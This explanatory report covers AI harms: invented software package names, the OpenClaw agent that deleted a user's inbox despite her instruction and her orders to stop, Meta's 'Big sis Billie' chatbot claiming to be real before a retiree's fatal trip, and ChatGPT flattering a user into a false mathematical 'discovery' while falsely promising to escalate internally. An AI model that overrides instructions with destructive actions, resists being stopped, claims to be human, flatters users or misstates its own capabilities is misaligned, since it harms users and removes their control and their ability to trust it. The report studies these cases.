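*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models invent software packages. Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. An earlier study of 16 models by Spracklen and colleagues found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model Churilov tested, did about as well as the commercial models, at 4.8%.

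These rates depend on how researchers check the package names. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because he counted correct code as wrong when a package's name differed from the name programmers use to load it. He later checked each name against the live registries. His figures describe models without access to a registry, and an agent that looks up packages before suggesting them might invent far fewer.

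All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products, although the registries block some of the names.

People seem to have registered few invented package names so far. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%, within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. He did not inspect most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers out. If 4% of suggested packages are invented and 1.1% of those names are later registered, about 4 suggestions in 10,000 lead to a newly registered package. The risk would be higher if attackers picked the names that models repeat most often.

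Besides the danger from new registrations, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had already hosted malware, which the registries later removed. Churilov did not measure how many programmers install what a model suggests, so his study shows that attackers have an opportunity but does not estimate the number of victims.

Checking that a package exists is sensible, but a programmer also has to check that it is the one they want. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for invented packages and tested it with 300 prompts on coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the packages it flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was *pil*, which resembles the usual abbreviation for a popular image library whose package is called Pillow.

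### An agent that lost its instruction

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an agent running on a computer at her home, to go through her main inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to," but the agent began deleting mail anyway.

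Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue sent the agent four messages, from a question about what it was doing to "STOP OPENCLAW". Willison describes screenshots in which the agent kept running commands, including one with a note to keep going until it had cleared everything old. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete mail.

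Yue had tried the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox, where the agent waited for her approval. She said that her real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. In compaction, the software replaces earlier text with a shorter summary when the context window fills up, so that the task can continue. The summary may omit an instruction.

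A successful trial could mislead her. Suppose, for illustration, the window holds 200,000 tokens and an average e-mail takes up 500. A test inbox of 50 e-mails uses 25,000 tokens, so the instruction stays in the window throughout. A real inbox of 1,000 e-mails needs 500,000, so the software has to compact the text at least twice. The small test would not have revealed this problem, however often she repeated it.

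According to CoClaw, an unofficial website about OpenClaw, nobody has independently confirmed that compaction removed the instruction. Compaction also can't fully explain why the agent continued after it was told to stop, because the orders to stop were new messages. The software may not have passed them to the model while a command was running, or the model may have received them and carried on.

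Yue's instruction didn't limit the agent's permissions. Other safeguards would have worked even after the instruction disappeared.

| Safeguard | What enforces it | If the model loses the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't delete until I tell you to" | The model's tendency to follow instructions | The agent can delete mail |
| Read-only access | The mail service | The deletion fails |
| Approval button for each deletion | The software around the model | The deletion waits for a click |
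| Separate backup | A copy the agent can't reach | The mail disappears, but the user can restore it |

Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake", and she was partly right. An agent that only had to suggest deletions did not need permission to make them, and a small inbox was a poor test for a large one. But she could not have known that the instruction had disappeared without a notification from the software. If her account is right, the product was badly designed, because it dropped a restriction without warning and gave her no reliable way to use her phone to stop the agent. The developers could have kept such restrictions out of the text that the software summarises, and had the program itself, instead of the model, carry out stop commands.

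Given her job, she probably didn't misunderstand language models in general. She seems to have mistakenly believed that this product would keep an instruction through a long task, and weeks of experience had given her reason to believe it. Read-only access would have protected her mail even if she still believed this.

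## Incidents in which a chatbot was taken for a person or an authority

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, seems to have believed that a chatbot flirting with him on Facebook Messenger was a young woman in New York. On the evening of 25 March 2025, he hurried out to catch a train to meet her, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the chat transcript, interviews with the family and an internal Meta document.

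### A persona that claimed to be real

Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first free appointment was three months away.

Meta had created the chatbot, "Big sis Billie", as a variant of a persona it launched in 2023 with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. Wongbandue's first message was the letter "T", apparently a typing mistake. He told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused, and at first he addressed it as a sister. Its replies professed romantic feelings and suggested meeting. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him an address in New York and a door code.

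Meta labeled the chat with a line at the top stating that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name in small type. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the persona's picture. A confused reader could easily have taken it as proof that Billie was a real person.

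The link between belief and action is clearer here than in most incidents, because Wongbandue had no other reason to travel. His family thought he would be robbed. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, his wife hid his phone, and his son called the police. They didn't find the chat until the next day, so nobody had told him that his friend was a program.

His false belief explains why he was out that night, but not why he fell. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. She is a bereaved relative, but the transcript gives her view some support, because he doubted the persona and asked whether it was real. He might have ignored an honest answer, as he ignored the labels, but it would have appeared in the messages he was reading, when he wanted to know.

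The whole transcript is about a thousand words long, and one false statement in it caused much of the harm. Xu and colleagues think harm from companionable chatbots usually builds up over a long relationship, but in this case it did not. A law requiring a notice at the start of the chat would have added little, because Meta already showed one.

Meta's internal rules for its AI products, a document of more than 200 pages, placed no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. The rules also allowed false information, such as telling someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals. They permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children until Reuters asked about this. Meta then removed the passages on children, which a spokesman called erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

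Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why its chatbots could claim to be real. When Horwitz published his report in August 2025, Meta had not changed the rules that let its chatbots give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults. Four months after Wongbandue died, Big sis Billie was still suggesting dates and invited a Reuters reporter to a real bar in Manhattan.

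### A discovery that ChatGPT confirmed

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada, knew that ChatGPT was a program but mistakenly treated it as an authority on mathematics and on itself. Over three weeks in May 2025, he came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula on which the future of the world depended, according to Longreads' (2025) summary of a New York Times investigation. Fortune (2025) reports that he had no history of mental illness.

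Brooks had reasons to trust ChatGPT. Toronto Life reports that he had used it for years to write emails, find recipes and work through his feelings after his marriage ended. He once asked it in a panic whether shepherd's pie could kill his dog. Useful answers to such questions may have made him trust it more on subjects where he couldn't judge the answers himself.

Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began with an ordinary question about mathematics. ChatGPT praised his ideas and then offered false evidence for them, including a claim that it had used his theory to break strong encryption. Futurism reports that when Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, the chatbot replied, "Not even remotely crazy." He came to believe that the systems behind the internet were in danger and began sending warnings to everyone he could find.

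He didn't accept all this passively. The Times found that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and that it reassured him each time. Fifty separate checks would have been strong evidence. If each had even a 10% chance of exposing a false theory, the chance that all 50 would miss it is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

But Brooks, like Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, had asked the source of a claim to confirm it. ChatGPT produced each reassurance from a conversation that already contained its earlier praise and reassurances, so the checks weren't independent. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude, told the Times that chatbots in long conversations can have difficulty recognising that their responses have become absurd and correcting course. Brooks finally stopped believing ChatGPT with help from Google's Gemini, which had taken no part in the conversation.

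ChatGPT also made false claims about what it could do. When Brooks tried to report its behaviour to OpenAI, it told him it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now". He asked for proof, and it described an automatic internal alert. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full transcript, called these false promises. Futurism reports that he wants companies to stop misleading users about what their AI can do.

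The transcript is good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote but weaker evidence of why Brooks believed it. He is now suing OpenAI, which gives him a reason to stress ChatGPT's influence. But a general warning that chatbots make mistakes would probably not have helped him much, because he already had doubts. He needed to know that ChatGPT could not test his theory or report itself, and that its reassurances were worth little, however often it repeated them.

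### Who deceives whom

Both chatbots deceived their users in the broad sense, which requires no intent. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues distinguish this from strict deception, in which a deceiver tries to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false in order to achieve a further goal. They call false beliefs that arise without such a plan "banal" deception, a term from Natale's work on media. People usually assume that what they read is true unless something seems wrong, and designers can create a setting in which nothing seems wrong.

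Meta gave a chatbot a woman's face and the name Billie, and placed its messages in the same inbox as those from Wongbandue's friends. Alison Lee, a former researcher at Meta, told Reuters that people have learned to treat that inbox as personal, which makes a chatbot in it seem more human. Reuters reported no evidence that anyone at Meta wanted users to think Billie was a real person, and the company did label the chatbot as AI. Meta's rules suggest it was indifferent to whether users believed she was real.

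There is also no evidence that the model wanted Wongbandue to make the journey. A model playing a flirtatious woman will tend to produce what such a character would say, including that she is real. Zhan and colleagues go further, arguing that language models lack the abilities that deliberate deception requires, such as forming a picture of another person's mind. Wongbandue would have read the same messages whether or not the model was capable of deliberate deception.

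Many people enjoy role-play in which a character insists that she is real, but the user has to know that it is fiction. Horwitz found no point in the transcript where Wongbandue asked for romantic role-play, which weakens the defense that he misread a piece of fiction. Meta could have made its chatbots answer truthfully when a user seemed to be asking in earnest whether they were human. The chatbots would sometimes misjudge this and interrupt a game, but a willing player would lose very little.

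ChatGPT's promise to alert OpenAI is harder to trace to a designer's choice, because no one had given it a persona whose story required such a promise. It resembles another chatbot's false claim to have set a reminder. OpenAI could still have reduced the risk, for instance by giving the model a working reporting tool or training it to say that it had none.

Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the UK and the United States, all of whom had received answers they considered deceptive. Half held the designers responsible, 21% held ChatGPT itself responsible, and 10% held users responsible. Some of the 21% may see the program as an agent that can deserve blame, but others may have meant the company.

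After this experience, 54% of them continued to use ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Only 9% said they always verified its answers. People who said they knew a lot about language models were more likely to continue, while those who knew less tended to cut back. The first group may have known how to handle false answers, or they may have been too confident.

The survey provides little evidence about cases as serious as Wongbandue's. The most common complaints were that answers were too simple (54%) or out of date (47%), which many people wouldn't call deception. The researchers also recruited only people who had encountered deceptive answers, so the results can't show how common such answers are.

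### Lawsuits over young and distressed users

Courts have allowed several lawsuits over emotional harm to go forward, but those rulings don't establish that a chatbot caused a death or an illness. At an early stage, a judge generally asks whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true.

Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide, brought the first of these suits to attract wide attention. She sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to invented characters. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the suit alleged that the company's chatbots drew a child into an exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as free speech. *Federal judge allows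 lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (Campbell, 2025) reports that a federal judge rejected that argument in May 2025 and let Garcia pursue Google over its part in developing the service. According to Mondaq, the case settled before the court reached the merits.

A Character.AI spokesperson told Reuters that the service prominently informs users that its characters aren't real people. That is a better answer to a claim that the company hid what its characters were than to a claim that they were dangerous to a teenager who knew they weren't real.

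Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

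Both sides' statements about the chats could be true, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and still write other things that make matters worse. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that some of its safeguards might not work in longer conversations, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. His earlier suicidal thoughts are more relevant to the question of cause, because they make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT could still have made a difference to someone already at risk.

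In February 2026, a California judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including those by the Raines and Brooks, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. According to the order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), OpenAI supported coordination, and Adam's father and one other plaintiff opposed it. The table also draws on Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* and a press release by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026).

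| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Latest step found in these sources |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Settled without a ruling on the merits |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT coached a 16-year-old towards suicide | Coordinated in February 2026; by mid-2026, no ruling on duty, defect or causation |
| *Brooks v. OpenAI* | A dangerous design fostered psychological dependency | Coordinated in February 2026 |
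| Two suits over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son | ChatGPT confirmed the son's delusions before he killed her and himself | One coordinated in California; a federal judge let the other proceed separately in April 2026 |
| Habib, Hill and Works suits against OpenAI | ChatGPT led a 15-year-old to suicide and two other users into psychosis | Filed in October 2026; lawyers expect them to join the coordinated cases |

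The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege that mistaken beliefs played a part. They argue in their petition that ChatGPT's human-like mannerisms lead people to treat it as a therapist or close friend. But they also blame its flattery, its memory of intimate details, and its weak safeguards. All three could harm someone who understood what ChatGPT was, so a court could hold OpenAI liable without deciding what any user believed.

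Character.AI's users also face a privacy risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and two days later a group of states warned the court about any sale of its data. The states' investigations had identified potential violations of consumer and privacy law. In November, Oregon's attorney general announced that an independent monitor would review the proposed sale (Nguyen, 2026, in *Keeping Kids Safe*).

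By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing an auction of Character.AI user data planned for 1 December. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The data included conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm and eating disorders, and risk scores that the company had given to some users. The states argued that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy, in which the company had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. Reading that policy would not have prepared users for the auction.

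### Whether chatbots cause delusions

Some psychiatrists think that a chatbot and a user can strengthen each other's false beliefs. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) name their theory after a condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion. They claim only that chatbots can play the part of someone who holds beliefs, not that chatbots literally hold them.

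In their account, people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on human judgements makes models agreeable. A user who suspects that colleagues are plotting receives a sympathetic reply that seems to confirm the suspicion. The user becomes more certain and writes more about the plot. The whole exchange enters the context window, which makes the chatbot more likely to reply as if the plot were real. The user may also grow more attached to the chatbot and see fewer people who might disagree.

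Dohnány and colleagues tested part of this loop with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user and one playing a chatbot. They gave the simulated users different levels of paranoia, and the chatbot one of six characters, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. Such a loop can therefore arise between two models, but people may not react as the simulated users did, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia.

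Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at UK clinics. Such patients may be especially vulnerable, since people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't easily infer cause from individual reports and don't know how common the problem is.

One difficulty is that many people would become ill anyway. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year. Among the 700 million weekly users that Dohnány and colleagues cite for ChatGPT, that would be

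700,000,000 × 20 / 100,000 = 140,000 people a year

even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would probably talk to it about their delusions, and some of the transcripts would look alarming. Illness can also lead to heavier use, for example when someone who can't sleep and distrusts their family talks to a chatbot all night.

Coincidence is a weaker explanation for what happened to Brooks. He had no history of mental illness, and ChatGPT supplied much of the false evidence. He also abandoned the theory after another chatbot helped him see that it was wrong, whereas psychotic delusions usually resist contrary evidence. He seems more likely to have been misled by a source he trusted, though nobody can diagnose him from press reports. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man who already had bipolar disorder and brought intense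 delusions to ChatGPT, which he says made them worse. Even if ChatGPT did not start an illness, it could have prolonged or deepened one.

It is also unclear how much these incidents depend on people seeing the chatbot as a person. Dohnány and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people's views of a chatbot's intelligence predicted changes in their beliefs better than their views of its consciousness did. That study used a general knowledge task, so it may not apply to someone in a crisis. But it fits the case of Brooks, who only had to think ChatGPT was good at mathematics to be misled. Dohnány and colleagues recommend teaching people how chatbots work so that they don't attribute human traits to them. Such teaching would not have corrected Brooks's main mistake unless it also covered what a chatbot can verify.

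Companion chatbots also seem to help some people. Dohnány and colleagues cite reports of greater happiness, useful advice without judgement, and fewer suicidal thoughts. Xu and colleagues mention students with nobody else to talk to, some of whom said a companion chatbot had eased their suicidal thoughts. Here too, it is unclear whether the chatbots caused the improvement, since people in a crisis often improve with time, and those who felt no benefit may have stopped using the chatbot.

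Xu and colleagues oppose removing warmth from all chatbots. They argue that a colder reply can hurt someone whose distress comes from not being believed, and that lonely users may move to products with fewer safeguards. These are reasonable objections to banning chatbot companionship, but not to stopping a persona from claiming to be human. Users who already know they are talking to a program would lose little if it said so when they asked.
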